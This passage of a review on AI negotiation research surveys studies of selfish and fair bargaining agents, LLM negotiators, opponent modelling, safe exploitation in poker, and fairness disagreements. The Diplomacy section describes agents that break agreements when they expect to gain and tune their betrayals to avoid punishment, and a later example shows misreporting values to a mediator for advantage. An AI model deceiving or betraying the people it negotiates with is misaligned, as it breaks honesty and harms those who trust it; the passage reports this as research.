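In *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023) varied the agent's goal and its training opponent independently. They used the original form of Deal or No Deal, in which players haggle in English, and had about 100 people negotiate with each of six agents.

Each agent had one of two rewards. The selfish reward was the agent's own score, and the fair reward was that score minus three quarters of the gap between the two sides' scores, whoever was ahead. Each agent also had one of three training partners. The first was a network that imitated recorded conversations between people. The other two were agents that had already trained against this imitator, one with the selfish reward and one with the fair reward. In the table, a failed negotiation counts as zero for both sides.

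| Agent's reward | Training partner | People's points | Agent's points | Total | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Imitator | 4.70 | 5.58 | 10.28 | 20% |
| Selfish | Fair agent | 4.59 | 5.20 | 9.79 | 24% |
| Selfish | Selfish agent | 6.18 | 5.90 | 12.09 | 10% |
| Fair | Imitator | 5.72 | 5.99 | 11.71 | 5% |
| Fair | Fair agent | 5.87 | 6.04 | 11.91 | 6% |
| Fair | Selfish agent | 5.59 | 5.80 | 11.39 | 5% |

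The training partner made a large difference to the selfish agents. Nearly 80% of the recorded conversations ended in a deal, so the imitator had learned to accept almost anything. An agent that trained with the imitator had little reason to learn to compromise, and a fifth of its negotiations with people failed. Training with a fair partner led to even more failures. A selfish partner refused one-sided deals, so an agent that trained with one had to make concessions, and its negotiations with people failed half as often as those of the agent trained with the imitator.

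In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a selfish learner can respond to a cooperative target by exploiting it. Chawla and colleagues' results suggest that the same can happen in a real negotiation, and that people then walk away. Using Nash bargaining to choose opponents for selfish policies carries this risk, although a PSRO target usually contains a wider range of opponents than a single fair agent.

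With the fair reward, the training partner mattered much less, and only 5% to 6% of negotiations failed. But the deals these agents reached were less efficient, totalling 12.0 to 12.7 points, compared with 12.8 to 13.4 for the selfish agents' deals. The reward formula may be partly responsible. Under it, a 5–5 deal is worth 5 and a 10–3 deal in the agent's favour is worth 4.75, so the agent would give up 3 points of the total to get an equal split. The Nash product is higher for the 10–3 deal, at 30, than for the 5–5 deal, at 25.

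Chawla and colleagues conclude that the selfish agent with a selfish training partner was the best of the six, but its total was only 0.18 points higher than the best fair agent's, well within the margin of error. The agents' own scores didn't differ significantly either. The study shows more clearly that a selfish agent can bargain well with people if it has trained against opponents who refuse bad deals. It didn't test the Nash product.

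### Negotiating with language models

Liao and colleagues trained GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, to play Deal or No Deal in English. In each round, two copies played 500 games, and the model then trained on the conversations with above-average scores. After ten rounds, copies of the model that maximised their own points agreed with each other in 96.4% of games, but the model agreed with people in only 76.5%. It also averaged fewer points with people, 4.9 instead of 5.8.

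The rules caused part of the drop. After talking, each side privately submitted its version of the deal, and both got nothing if the versions didn't match. People sometimes made mistakes at this step. In Li and colleagues' game, players made formal proposals and accepted them with a click, so this problem didn't arise. That helps explain their agents' much higher deal rate.

Liao and colleagues also trained models to maximise the difference between their own score and the other side's. In early tests, even the best of these models routinely failed to reach deals with people. Models trained to maximise the total score reached deals with people in 64% of games, but the people playing with them were also scored on the total. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when an agent that takes both sides' scores into account plays with a person who cares only about their own, as in Li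 and colleagues' study.

More capable models have done better against more skilled people. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had business students negotiate with OpenAI's GPT-5 at the end of a negotiation course. When they negotiated the price of a property, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus, which is the total gain over what the two sides would get without a deal. When they negotiated several terms of a job offer, the students took 53.8%, which wasn't statistically significantly different from an even split.

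The job negotiation is the closer parallel to Deal or No Deal, because both sides can gain by trading things they value differently. GPT-5 had a clear advantage only in the negotiation over price, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Zhu and colleagues also gave the model extra steps for tracking the other side's preferences and planning ahead, but these did not significantly increase its share in the price negotiation. Their main analyses covered 68 negotiations over price and 40 over the job, so they could have missed moderate effects.

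Groups can also reach similar average gains by bargaining in very different ways. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), groups of three traded coloured chips whose values were partly private. In the medium version of the game, groups of people achieved 59% of the highest possible total gain and groups of GPT-4o models 62%. But the models made cautious, generous offers that other models usually accepted, while people made offers that looked fairer and were refused more often.

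Qian and colleagues also tested agents that explicitly modelled their opponents. Each agent kept a probability for every set of values the others might have, proposed the trade with the highest expected gain for itself, and ruled out values that didn't fit the replies. Groups of these agents achieved 74% to 80% of the possible gain, even though many of their aggressive proposals failed. However, the agents assumed that others would accept any trade that benefited them, while people often turn down offers they consider unfair. The experiment never grouped people with agents, so it doesn't show whether the agents would keep their advantage when bargaining with people.

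### Being seen as an AI

In Li and colleagues' study, the screen called the opponent only "the other player". People may bargain differently when they believe they face a machine. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) measured this in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* by labelling some players as AI, although every player was a person.

Their 2,234 participants played in groups of three for ten rounds. Each round, the group had 12 points to divide, and any two players could agree on a division without the third. In groups that mixed players labelled "Human" and "AI", those labelled "AI" earned about 18% less per round. When players labelled "Human" faced one opponent of each kind, their opening offers gave 3.3 points to the human and 2.4 to the supposed AI.

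Some of the gap arose because groups left "AI" players out of deals more often, which can't happen in a two-player game. But Godazgar and colleagues attribute 71% of the gap to "AI" players getting smaller payoffs when they were included. The gap remained when all three players agreed, and it showed little sign of shrinking over the ten rounds. Telling participants that the AI was acting for a human made no clear difference.

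Lower offers of this kind would be a particular problem for an agent like Fair, which already accepted less from people than people gave each other. Its opponent model would not correct for the label, because no policy in its training pool treated an AI differently from a person.

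## Does bargaining do better than exploiting the opponent?

An agent that maximises the Nash product gives up points whenever it could have exploited its opponent. A designer could judge whether this is worthwhile by the agent's scores against one particular opponent, its average score across everyone it might meet, or its scores after the other players have adapted. These comparisons give different answers for the five agents in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search with Generative Models*, which also played one another.

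### Five agents in one table

Each row gives one agent's average points against the agent at the top of the column. Bold marks the best reply to each opponent.

| | DQN | Competitive 1 | Competitive 2 | Cooperative | Fair | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DQN** | 4.85 | 4.98 | 5.02 | 7.05 | **6.96** | 5.77 |
| **Competitive 1** | 3.75 | 4.97 | 4.66 | **7.19** | 6.70 | 5.45 |
| **Competitive 2** | 3.20 | **5.30** | **5.04** | 6.84 | 6.86 | 5.45 |
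| **Cooperative** | **5.63** | 4.43 | 4.32 | 6.67 | 6.64 | 5.54 |
| **Fair** | 5.47 | 4.43 | 4.19 | 6.59 | 6.52 | 5.44 |

A bargaining agent is the best reply to only one opponent, DQN. DQN concedes so little that Competitive 2 gets just 3.20 points against it, while the Cooperative agent accepts deals worth 5.63. DQN or one of the competitive agents scores highest against each of the other four opponents.

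DQN also has the highest average across all five opponents, and it earned the most from people. But the agents' averages differ by only a third of a point, while their opponents' averages differ far more. Opponents average 6.9 points against the Cooperative agent and 6.7 against the Fair one, but only 4.6 to 4.8 against the rest. Replacing Competitive 2 with the Cooperative agent would raise the designer's own average by 0.09 points and the opponents' average by 2.2.

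These averages also depend on which agents are in the population. Without DQN, both competitive agents would outscore both bargaining agents against every remaining opponent.

Perfect opponent modelling would add little here. A player who always recognised the opponent and switched to the best reply in the table would average 6.02 points, a quarter of a point more than DQN. Two Cooperative agents get 6.67 points each without exploiting each other.

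### Which agents survive when others adapt?

Suppose two players each choose an agent to bargain for them, either the Cooperative agent or one rival. The table gives a player's score in each situation.

| Rival | Rival against Cooperative | Both Cooperative | Both use the rival | Cooperative against rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive 2 | 6.84 | 6.67 | 5.04 | 4.32 |
| DQN | 7.05 | 6.67 | 4.85 | 5.63 |

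Choosing between the Cooperative agent and Competitive 2 is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player scores more with Competitive 2 whatever the other chooses, but each would score 1.63 points more if both chose the Cooperative agent than if both chose Competitive 2. Choosing between the Cooperative agent and DQN is a game of chicken. Each player does best as the only one using DQN, and both do worst if both use it. These classifications are inferences from the average scores; Li and colleagues don't analyse the five agents this way.

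When all five agents are available, Competitive 2 against itself is the only pairing in which neither player would gain by switching. If everybody starts with the Cooperative agent, a player gains most by switching to Competitive 1. Once everybody uses Competitive 1, a player gains most by switching to Competitive 2. Each switch raises the score of the first player to make it, but the average score falls from 6.67 to 5.04.

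Bargaining can also survive in a mixed population. If a third of the players use DQN and the rest use the Cooperative agent, everyone averages 6.33 points and nobody gains by switching. Competitive 1 would average only 6.06 and Competitive 2 only 5.65, because both do badly against DQN. DQN, a hard bargainer, therefore keeps out the Competitive agents that would otherwise displace the Cooperative one.

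Some of these conclusions rest on tiny differences. Against Competitive 2, a copy of Competitive 2 scores 5.04 and DQN scores 5.02. If the true order were reversed, no pairing would be stable. The prisoner's dilemma depends on a gap of 0.17 points, between 6.84 and 6.67. If the order of those two scores were reversed, two players using the Cooperative agent would have no reason to switch to Competitive 2.

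Li and colleagues give no margins of error for these scores. The confidence intervals from their games with people imply that an agent's score varies by about 3 points from game to game. If each cell averages 200 games, as in their training tables, the difference between two cells has a standard error of about 0.3. Gaps of 0.02 and 0.17 could easily be noise. Competitive 1's advantage of 0.52 over the Cooperative agent when both face a Cooperative opponent is also uncertain, but the two-point difference in what opponents earn is far too large to be noise.

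### A selfish planner that infers goals

The table is also an incomplete test of exploitation, because neither competitive agent updates a belief about its opponent during play. *Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments via Hierarchical Opponent Modeling and Planning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents HOP, a planner that does update such a belief. HOP maximises its own reward and has no fairness criterion.

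HOP assumes that every other player pursues one of a few goals, such as hunting a stag or a hare. A neural network learns from past games how players with each goal behave. HOP then updates its beliefs at two speeds.

During a game, HOP uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each goal after every action. Suppose it starts with a 50% probability that a player wants the stag, and the player steps towards a hare. If hare hunters take that step 60% of the time and stag hunters 20%, the probability that the player wants the stag falls to 25%. A second such step lowers it to 10%.

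Between games, HOP revises the belief that it will start the next game with:

new starting belief = α × old starting belief + (1 − α) × outcome,

where the outcome is 1 for the goal the player pursued in the last game and 0 for every other goal. Huang and colleagues set α to 0.95 when testing HOP with strangers. If HOP starts out 80% sure that a player hunts stags, one game of hare hunting lowers this to 76%, and ten games lower it to 48%. A smaller α would forget the past faster but make the belief jumpier.

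To choose a move, HOP samples a goal for each of the other players from its beliefs and runs a tree search of 200 simulations. It does this five or eight times, depending on the game, and averages each move's value across the searches. GenBR combines all its guesses in one tree, whereas HOP plans separately for each sample, treating the sampled goals as certain. HOP therefore gives a move no extra value for revealing the other players' goals.

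### Stags and snowdrifts

Huang and colleagues tested HOP in two games with four players on a grid. In the stag hunt, a hare is worth 1 point and one player can catch it alone. A stag is worth 10 points, shared among the hunters, but it takes at least two players to catch. In the snowdrift game, clearing any of the six drifts earns every player 6 points, but the players who clear it lose 4 points between them, so each player would prefer that someone else clear it.

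When four copies of HOP trained together on the snowdrift game, each earned close to 30 points, the average when they clear every drift. In a stag hunt with only one stag, most of the other methods settled for hares or wavered. HOP learned to hunt the stag, as did a version without goal inference and a group of agents that shared their rewards. The reward-sharing agents earned less than HOP, apparently because some learned to let others hunt for them.

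The researchers then placed one HOP agent with three unfamiliar players for 2,400 steps and measured its reward over the last 600. They scaled the reward so that 1 equals the reward of an agent trained at length against the same players and 0 equals that of the worst method compared.

| The three other players | Stag hunt, one stag | Stag hunt, two stags | Snowdrift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
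| Never cooperate | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Selfish learners | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.39 |
| Reward-sharing learners | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.65 |

HOP scored best or tied for best in most cases. Against three players who never cooperated, it scored far more than an agent trained to share rewards, which got 0.09 and 0.06 in the two stag hunts and 0.38 in the snowdrift game. In one stag hunt, HOP scored clearly lower than a selfish learner that already preferred hares, which was the right choice when the other players hunted hares.

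HOP's score of 0.48 in the snowdrift game is more surprising. Against three players who always clear the snow, a selfish agent should do nothing and collect 36 points. HOP fell well short of that, so it was probably still clearing some of the snow. The version that didn't infer goals scored 0.67. So even a planner that aims only at its own reward can miss a chance to exploit others. HOP may have done so because it had learned to cooperate with copies of itself.

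These results favour planning with an opponent model over a fixed habit of cooperating. They are weaker evidence on whether bargaining does better than selfishness, because no agent in the study maximised a Nash product and the reward-sharing agents didn't search. Huang and colleagues supplied the possible goals by hand, and the players could see the whole grid. In Deal or No Deal, HOP would have to infer private values from a few offers. The study included no human players, and Huang and colleagues warn that a self-interested planner may not act in people's best interests.

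### When does self-interest lead to cooperation?

The answer is clearer if we reduce each game to two players and one decision. The table shows one player's score and includes the earlier prisoner's dilemma for comparison.

| Game | Both cooperate | Only this player cooperates | Only the other cooperates | Neither cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Snowdrift | 4 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
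| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |

In the stag hunt, cooperating is the best response if the other player is more than 20% likely to cooperate. An accurate opponent model is then enough to produce cooperation, even if neither player cares about the other.

In the snowdrift game, a selfish player should cooperate only if the other is less than 50% likely to do so. Opponent modelling still helps to get the snow cleared, but the player who expects the other to do nothing ends up doing the work. The players' total is 8 points whether they share the work or one of them does it all. The Nash product is 16 if they share and 12 if one does it all, so a bargaining agent prefers to share, while a selfish one prefers to leave the work to the other player.

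In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the best response under any belief about the opponent, so a better opponent model doesn't change the player's choice. Cooperation requires different objectives, an enforceable agreement, or repeated play in which players can punish defection.

Self-interest can also limit unfairness when players choose their partners. In one variation of the stag hunt, Huang and colleagues gave one of three HOP agents a triple share of any stag it helped to catch, so a partner hunting with it would get only 2.5 of the 10 points. The other two agents moved back and forth to mislead it, then left and caught a stag together. They did this because it earned them 5 points each, not because they were trying to be fair. This limit on unfairness doesn't apply when two people divide a single pool of items, because neither has another partner to choose.

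### The cost of exploiting the wrong opponent

Trying to exploit an opponent can lose points when the opponent model is wrong. Suppose a player can play as either the Cooperative agent or Competitive 1 from the five-agent table, and the opponent is either the Cooperative agent or DQN. Competitive 1 earns 0.52 points more than the Cooperative agent against a Cooperative opponent, but 1.88 less against DQN. It is the better choice only if the player is more than 78% sure of facing the Cooperative agent.

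Poker researchers have studied this problem most closely. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, typically observed a poker program for 5 million hands, built a model of it and computed a best response. The response to A60, a very weak program, beat it by 2,170 units per 1,000 hands, where a unit is the size of a small bet, but lost to all seven other programs it played. Responses to the other programs even lost to A60, because they were built to exploit different mistakes.

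Their remedy, the restricted Nash response, limits how far the player trusts the model. The player assumes that the opponent has to follow the model for the whole hand with probability *p*, and can otherwise play however they like. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes this as two copies of the game joined by a coin toss that only the opponent sees. The player then uses an equilibrium strategy for this modified game, which is an ordinary equilibrium strategy at *p* = 0 and a full best response to the model at *p* = 1.

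Suppose Alice is playing rock-paper-scissors, where a win is worth 1 point and a loss −1, and her model is that Bob always plays rock. Always playing paper earns her 1 point per round if the model is right, but loses 1 point per round if Bob switches to scissors. With *p* at 0.5, the restricted response plays paper two thirds of the time and rock one third. It earns an average of two thirds of a point per round against rock and loses at most one third on average, whatever Bob does. Playing all three moves equally often averages 0 points against any strategy, including always playing rock.

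Johanson and colleagues proved that if a restricted response can lose at most ε relative to equilibrium play, no other strategy with the same limit does better against the model. Because poker is zero-sum, an opponent who is free to maximise their own winnings also minimises the player's. A strategy that kept to the limit and won more against the model would therefore score higher in the modified game, so the restricted response would not be an equilibrium strategy.

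In full Texas hold'em, in the same units, the three approaches to A60 compare as follows:

| Strategy | Against A60 | Average over eight opponents | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to A60 | 2,170 | −142 | −701 |
| Restricted response to A60 | 582 | 78 | −45 |
| Near-equilibrium play | 93 | 56 | 0 |

The restricted response keeps about a quarter of the winnings from A60 and avoids the heavy losses against the other programs. Its higher average comes entirely from A60. Against the other seven programs it averages about 7, while near-equilibrium play averages 51, so a player who rarely meets A60 would do better with near-equilibrium play.

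### Limiting losses during play

An opponent can also make the model wrong on purpose. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) describes players who adopt one style to attract a counter-strategy and then exploit it. Safe exploitation is meant to limit such losses. Jeary and Turrini (2023) define it in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* as trying to profit from an opponent's mistakes while still guaranteeing at least the value of the game in expectation.

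*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) allows a small, fixed loss below that value. The agent begins with equilibrium play and counts how often the opponent takes each kind of action. It treats a habit as a weakness only once the statistics clearly distinguish it from equilibrium play. It then computes several restricted responses and, before using one, calculates the most that any opponent could win against it. If that exceeds the allowed loss, the agent rejects the response. A wrong model can therefore reduce the agent's profit but can't raise its expected loss above the limit.

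With a budget of 0.15 chips per hand in Leduc poker, the agent earned 0.21 chips per hand more than equilibrium play. With perfect knowledge of the opponents, it would have earned 1.17. Playing a full best response to the same model half the time earned slightly more, 0.23, but risked losing up to 2.04. Li and Huang also tried an opponent that faked a weakness and then punished the agent for responding to it. This trick cost the agent 0.009 chips per hand, compared with 1.25 when it had no budget.

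The main drawback is the delay before the agent can act. If an opponent takes some action 28% of the time instead of 10%, confirming the difference takes around 1,000 observations. Among 12 opponents with many small weaknesses, the agent found something to exploit in one of them after 800 hands and in seven after 5,000.

In Deal or No Deal, GenBR can form a confident belief about a person from five offers or fewer, but only by assuming that the person resembles a policy in its pool. Li and Huang's agent doesn't make this assumption, and if GenBR required as much evidence as that agent does, it would almost never exploit anyone.

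*AlphaExploitem* (2026) relies on learning instead of a computed limit. Its agent earned more than a baseline agent against every weak test opponent in two small poker games, and it came close to breaking even with an equilibrium player in Leduc poker. The Leduc result suggests that the agent is generally strong, but an equilibrium player doesn't try to exploit weaknesses, so the result doesn't limit how much an opponent who studied the agent could win.

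### Why the poker guarantee doesn't carry over

In poker, every chip one player loses goes to the other, so limiting what the opponent can win also limits what the agent can lose. Li and Huang's proof uses this fact directly.

This reasoning fails in the hat dispute. Yielding is safer for Alice because it guarantees her at least 3 points, whereas holding out leaves her with nothing if Bob also holds out. Judging her strategies by what Bob can win makes holding out look safer, because he can then get at most 3 points, by yielding, but can get 10 by holding out if she yields.

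Restricted responses have a related problem. If Alice doesn't trust her model at all, she sets *p* to 0 and plays an equilibrium strategy. In poker that would protect her from any opponent, but in the hat dispute the strategy could be to hold out. The free opponent in the modified game gives way to a stubborn Alice because he is trying to maximize his own score, but a real Bob might not give way.

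Safe exploitation also lacks its usual standard in the hat dispute. A two-player zero-sum game has one value, but the hat dispute has equilibria worth 10, 3 and about 4.6 points to Alice, so "at least the equilibrium payoff" has no single meaning. *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* instead uses the minimax payoff, which a player can secure even against an opponent trying to minimize it. That payoff exists in any finite game. In the two-choice hat dispute, it is the 3 points Alice gets by yielding. In the full game of Deal or No Deal, it is 0 because Bob can refuse every deal, so even the most reckless strategy meets the standard.

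A player can get more modest protection if it can avoid the worst outcome alone. Zhu and Lin tested planners for agents crossing a shared grid to private destinations, which is not a zero-sum task. One simple planner considers only moves that cannot lead to a collision, whatever the other agents do, and takes the shortest route among them. It performed well in most scenarios but could get stuck permanently behind a stopped agent.

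Alice can guarantee a deal only by accepting an offer that Bob has already made. Suppose his latest proposal gives her the three balls, worth 3 points in total, and she has one turn left. If she asks for the hat and the balls instead, she gets 10 points if he accepts and nothing if he refuses, so asking raises her expected score only if he is more than 30% likely to accept.

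## What if agreements can be broken, or the parties disagree about fairness?

In Deal or No Deal, the program awards the points as soon as one player accepts an offer, so neither player can back out. Bargaining theory makes a similar assumption. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash has the parties agree on a joint plan that "should be assumed to be enforceable". The coin toss for the hat depends on this assumption. Both players expect 6.5 points before the toss, but afterwards the loser gets only 3 and would do better to demand another toss. If the loser could do that, the toss would not decide who gets the hat.

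### Choosing contracts in Diplomacy

In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) studied agents that can break their agreements. In Diplomacy, seven players fight for territory on a map of Europe. One player's unit can support another's attack, so players gain by coordinating. Each turn they negotiate and then all move at once, and the rules don't require them to keep their promises.

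Kramár and colleagues started with agents that had learned to play without communicating, first by imitating human games and then by reinforcement learning. Each agent had a policy network, which suggests moves, and a value network, which estimates every player's chance of winning. They froze both networks and added negotiation, so negotiators and silent agents had the same underlying skill.

A contract limits what two players may do on the next turn. In a peace contract, they agree not to attack each other. Each agent simulates the next turn with and without the contract, and proposes peace if its own estimated chance of winning is higher with it. The contract takes effect if both propose it.

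A more detailed kind of contract fixes every move that the two players will make on the next turn. A player can have between 10²¹ and 10⁶⁴ legal actions, so the agents search only a sample of the possible contracts:

1. Sample. Draw many actions for both players from the policy network, and keep those with the highest weighted sum of the two players' chances of winning.
2. Combine. Pair the remaining actions to form candidate contracts.
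3. Simulate. Sample actions for the other five players, and use the value network to estimate how each contract would change both partners' chances.
4. Compare. Propose the contract with the largest Nash product.

Each agent then chooses one contract from those it has proposed or received, and a contract takes effect if both partners choose it.

A player who turns down one partner may sign with another, so the disagreement point depends on what each player could get elsewhere. The agents estimate this by also simulating the other negotiations. Suppose France has a 10% chance of winning without a deal and Germany has 20%. One contract would raise these to 14% and 23%, and another to 12% and 25%. With gains measured in percentage points, the Nash products are 4 × 3 = 12 and 2 × 5 = 10, so the agents prefer the first contract. If Germany could reach 22% by dealing with England instead, the products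 would be 4 × 1 = 4 and 2 × 3 = 6, and the agents would prefer the second.

When contracts were binding, agents that negotiated detailed contracts won up to 2.49 times as often as silent agents in the same games. Agents that could only agree on peace won up to 56% more often than silent agents. The peace agents didn't use Nash bargaining, but they also couldn't sign detailed contracts, and no group chose detailed contracts by another rule. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the advantage came from Nash bargaining. Only one player can win, so the gains came at other players' expense. Nash bargaining balanced the interests of the two partners and ignored those of the other five players.

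### Breaking promises, and punishing it

Kramár and colleagues then let some agents break their contracts. A Simple Deviator signs contracts and plays as if it hadn't. A Conditional Deviator assumes its partner will keep the contract, looks for the best move against that partner, and breaks the contract whenever it expects to gain.

Both kinds of deviator won significantly more often than negotiators that kept their word, and Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often. An accurate opponent model makes this worse, because a partner that reliably keeps its promises is easy to predict and therefore to exploit.

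The researchers tried two defences. Binary Negotiators refuse to deal with a player who has broken a contract with them. Sanctioning Agents go further and, for the rest of the game, maximise their own chance of winning minus the deviator's. Suppose one move would leave a Sanctioning Agent with a 20% chance of winning and the deviator with 30%, and another would leave them with 16% and 20%. The differences are −10 and −4 percentage points, so the agent picks the second move, giving up 4 points of its own chance to lower the deviator's by 10.

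Binary Negotiators greatly reduced the Conditional Deviators' advantage. Sanctioning Agents reversed that advantage when they outnumbered the deviators, and the deviators then won much less often than the agents they had betrayed.

Conditional Deviators do badly against sanctions partly because they break contracts for even a slight gain, which provokes punishment early. Kramár and colleagues therefore built a Learned Deviator, which breaks a contract only when the immediate gain is above one threshold and its opponents' ability to retaliate is below another. They tested many pairs of thresholds against six Sanctioning Agents.

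At the best settings, the Learned Deviator won 1.7% more often than a Sanctioning Agent with peace contracts and 1.0% more often with detailed contracts. If every game has one winner, a 1.7% advantage means winning about 14.5% of games instead of 14.3%. A rough calculation suggests that chance alone could produce such a gap over the approximately 40,000 games played at each setting. Choosing the best of many settings also inflates the result.

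There is still good reason to expect a small real advantage from deviating. With peace contracts, the Learned Deviator broke agreements on turn 82 on average, in games that averaged 101 turns. Punishment stops when the game ends, so it deters less as the end approaches, and weak opponents can't punish much at any point. The threat of punishment worked for most of the game, and the Learned Deviator kept 99.8% of its peace contracts and 99.7% of its detailed ones.

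Sanctions may not last if all the agents keep learning. Punishing others puts the punisher at a disadvantage, so an agent that cares only about winning may learn to stop, and breaking contracts would then be worthwhile again. Kramár and colleagues describe a population of Sanctioning Agents as only near an equilibrium. *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022) suggests having agents meet over several games or track reputations, so that a betrayal near the end of one game could hurt the betrayer in the next.

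### Two fair rules and no deal

Enforcement doesn't help if the parties can't reach an agreement. In the game with two hats, Nash's rule gives Alice 6 points and Bob 10, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each about 7.33. Both rules rest on reasonable axioms, so each player can sincerely defend the one that gives them more. If Alice will accept only the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome and Bob only the Nash one, both get 0.

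*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny et al., 2021) studies disagreements about fairness between agents that different organisations train separately. Two companies might each build a negotiator around a reasonable idea of fairness and discover only when the agents meet that the two ideas conflict.

Disagreement about fairness arises in asymmetric games. In the dispute over one hat, which is symmetric, a fair coin toss satisfies every impartial rule, meaning every rule that ignores which player is which. Even in asymmetric games, impartiality excludes some demands. If one possible agreement gives the first player 15 and the second 10, and the other gives them 1 and 11, no impartial rule favours the other agreement.

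Stastny and colleagues' simplest example is a version of the concert game. Meeting at Bach is worth 4 to Alice and 1 to Bob, and meeting at Stravinsky is worth 2 to each. Bach gives the highest total, while Stravinsky is best for whoever is worse off. A fair coin toss between the two concerts maximises the Nash product. It gives Alice an average of 3 and Bob 1.5, for a product of 4.5, compared with 4 for either concert alone. If one agent insists on Bach and the other on Stravinsky, they never meet, and both score 0.

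### When fairness looks like betrayal

The researchers trained agents on a repeated version of this game and on an asymmetric coin-collecting game. For comparison, they used a repeated prisoner's dilemma and an ordinary coin game, which each have one obvious way to cooperate.

They used two learning methods. The first, a form of tit-for-tat, learns a cooperative policy that maximises a chosen measure of welfare, and punishes partners who depart from that policy. The second, LOLA, has no explicit measure of welfare, but each agent accounts for how its behaviour affects what the other learns.

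In the comparison games, agents typically cooperated even with partners they hadn't trained with. In the asymmetric games, they did somewhat worse with a separately trained partner that used the same fairness rule, and much worse with one that used a different rule. LOLA agents failed in the concert game even though they had no built-in fairness rule. Some pairs had settled on one concert and some on the other, so agents from different pairs could go to different concerts.

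In the asymmetric coin game, the players can collect a Cooperation coin together, or one of them can take a Disagreement coin alone. Always collecting Cooperation coins gives the highest total payoff but benefits one player more. Agents trained to limit inequality therefore sometimes let the worse-off player take a Disagreement coin. Tit-for-tat agents classified some of these moves as defection and punished them. In Diplomacy, a contract defines exactly what counts as a breach. Without a contract, agents that punish defection to deter it can end up repeatedly retaliating against each other because they disagree about what is fair.

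Stastny and colleagues' remedy is to give each agent a list of acceptable welfare measures. If its partner seems to be following a different measure, the agent picks again from its own list, and it punishes only real defection. The table shows the results in the coin game, with the game's two roles as rows and columns. A score of 0 means cooperation failed, and 1 means the best possible outcome by at least one of the two measures.

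| | Maximises total | Limits inequality | Accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Maximises total** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Limits inequality** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Accepts either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Two agents with different fixed measures scored only 0.12 in one arrangement of roles, but 0.92 with the roles reversed. In the low-scoring arrangement, making either agent flexible recovered most of the lost score. The scores probably differ because only the worse-off player has a claim to the Disagreement coins, so no dispute arises if that player is content to maximise the total.

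### The price of flexibility

A flexible agent is also easier to exploit. Suppose that in the game with two hats, Alice and Bob can each insist on their preferred rule or accept either one. If both are flexible, they end up with each rule half the time.

| | Bob insists on Nash | Bob accepts either |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice insists on Kalai–Smorodinsky** | 0, 0 | 7.33, 7.33 |
| **Alice accepts either** | 6, 10 | 6.67, 8.67 |

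Each player does best by insisting if the other is flexible, and by being flexible if the other insists. The original hat dispute had the same structure, so the players now have to bargain over which fairness rule to use.

Stastny and colleagues argue that this tradeoff is unavoidable. Suppose each rule's outcome is a Nash equilibrium, and each player follows the strategy for the rule they prefer. Alice then can't get more than 6 points, because Bob is playing his part in the 6–10 equilibrium, and it wouldn't be an equilibrium if she could do better against him. By the same argument, Bob can't get more than 7.33. These are upper limits, and both players may get nothing. An agent that does better than this against rival rules has to give up its equilibrium strategy, which leaves it open to exploitation.

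Li and colleagues' bargaining agents are less rigid than a player who insists on one rule, because they score outcomes by their Nash product. Suppose Bob is such an agent and correctly predicts that Alice will refuse 6–10 but accept 7–8. He offers 7–8, because a product of 56 is better than 0. But he would also accept 9–4 if Alice refused anything less, because 36 is better than 0. This helps explain why people scored more than the Fair agent when they bargained with it. Both bargaining agents maximised the same product, so the games between them didn't test what happens when agents disagree about fairness.

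Stastny and colleagues gave the agents full knowledge of each other's rewards. Without that knowledge, a disagreement about fairness is hard even to recognise. If Alice asks for both hats and two balls, she may follow a different fairness rule, value the balls highly, or be bluffing.

### Why secret values are a problem for Nash's rule

Nash's rule requires the parties to know each other's preferences, because it selects from a set of payoff pairs. If Bob's preferences are secret, Alice doesn't know which pairs are possible. She can ask him, but his answer affects what he gets, so he may have a reason to lie.

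Suppose a mediator asks Alice and Bob for their values in the game with two hats, then picks the deal with the largest Nash product. If both are honest, Alice gets the two hats, for 6 points, and Bob gets 10. If Alice instead claims that the book is worth 2 to her, each hat 1 and each ball 2, the largest reported product is 6 × 6 = 36, for a deal that gives her both hats and two balls. Her true score rises to 8, and Bob's falls to 6. The lie works because she understates the value of the hats, which Bob doesn't want, and overstates the value of the balls.

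The lie is risky if she isn't sure what Bob wants. If his values were the same as hers, honesty would earn each of them 5 points, but after her lie the mediator would give Bob the hats and leave her the book and the balls, worth 4 points to her. If the only other possibility is that he doesn't want the hats, lying earns her more points on average when she thinks that possibility is more than one third likely.

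### Bargaining solutions that allow for lying

When values are secret, a bargaining solution has to specify an outcome for every combination of values the players might have. It also has to be incentive-compatible, meaning each player does best by being honest if the other is.

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten made an early attempt at this problem in *A Generalized Nash Solution for Two-Person Bargaining Games with Incomplete Information* (1972). They modelled the negotiation as a game and considered only the payoffs from certain especially stable equilibria, along with lotteries over them, so the players choose among outcomes they could reach without trusting each other's word. Their axioms select the payoffs that maximise a generalised Nash product.

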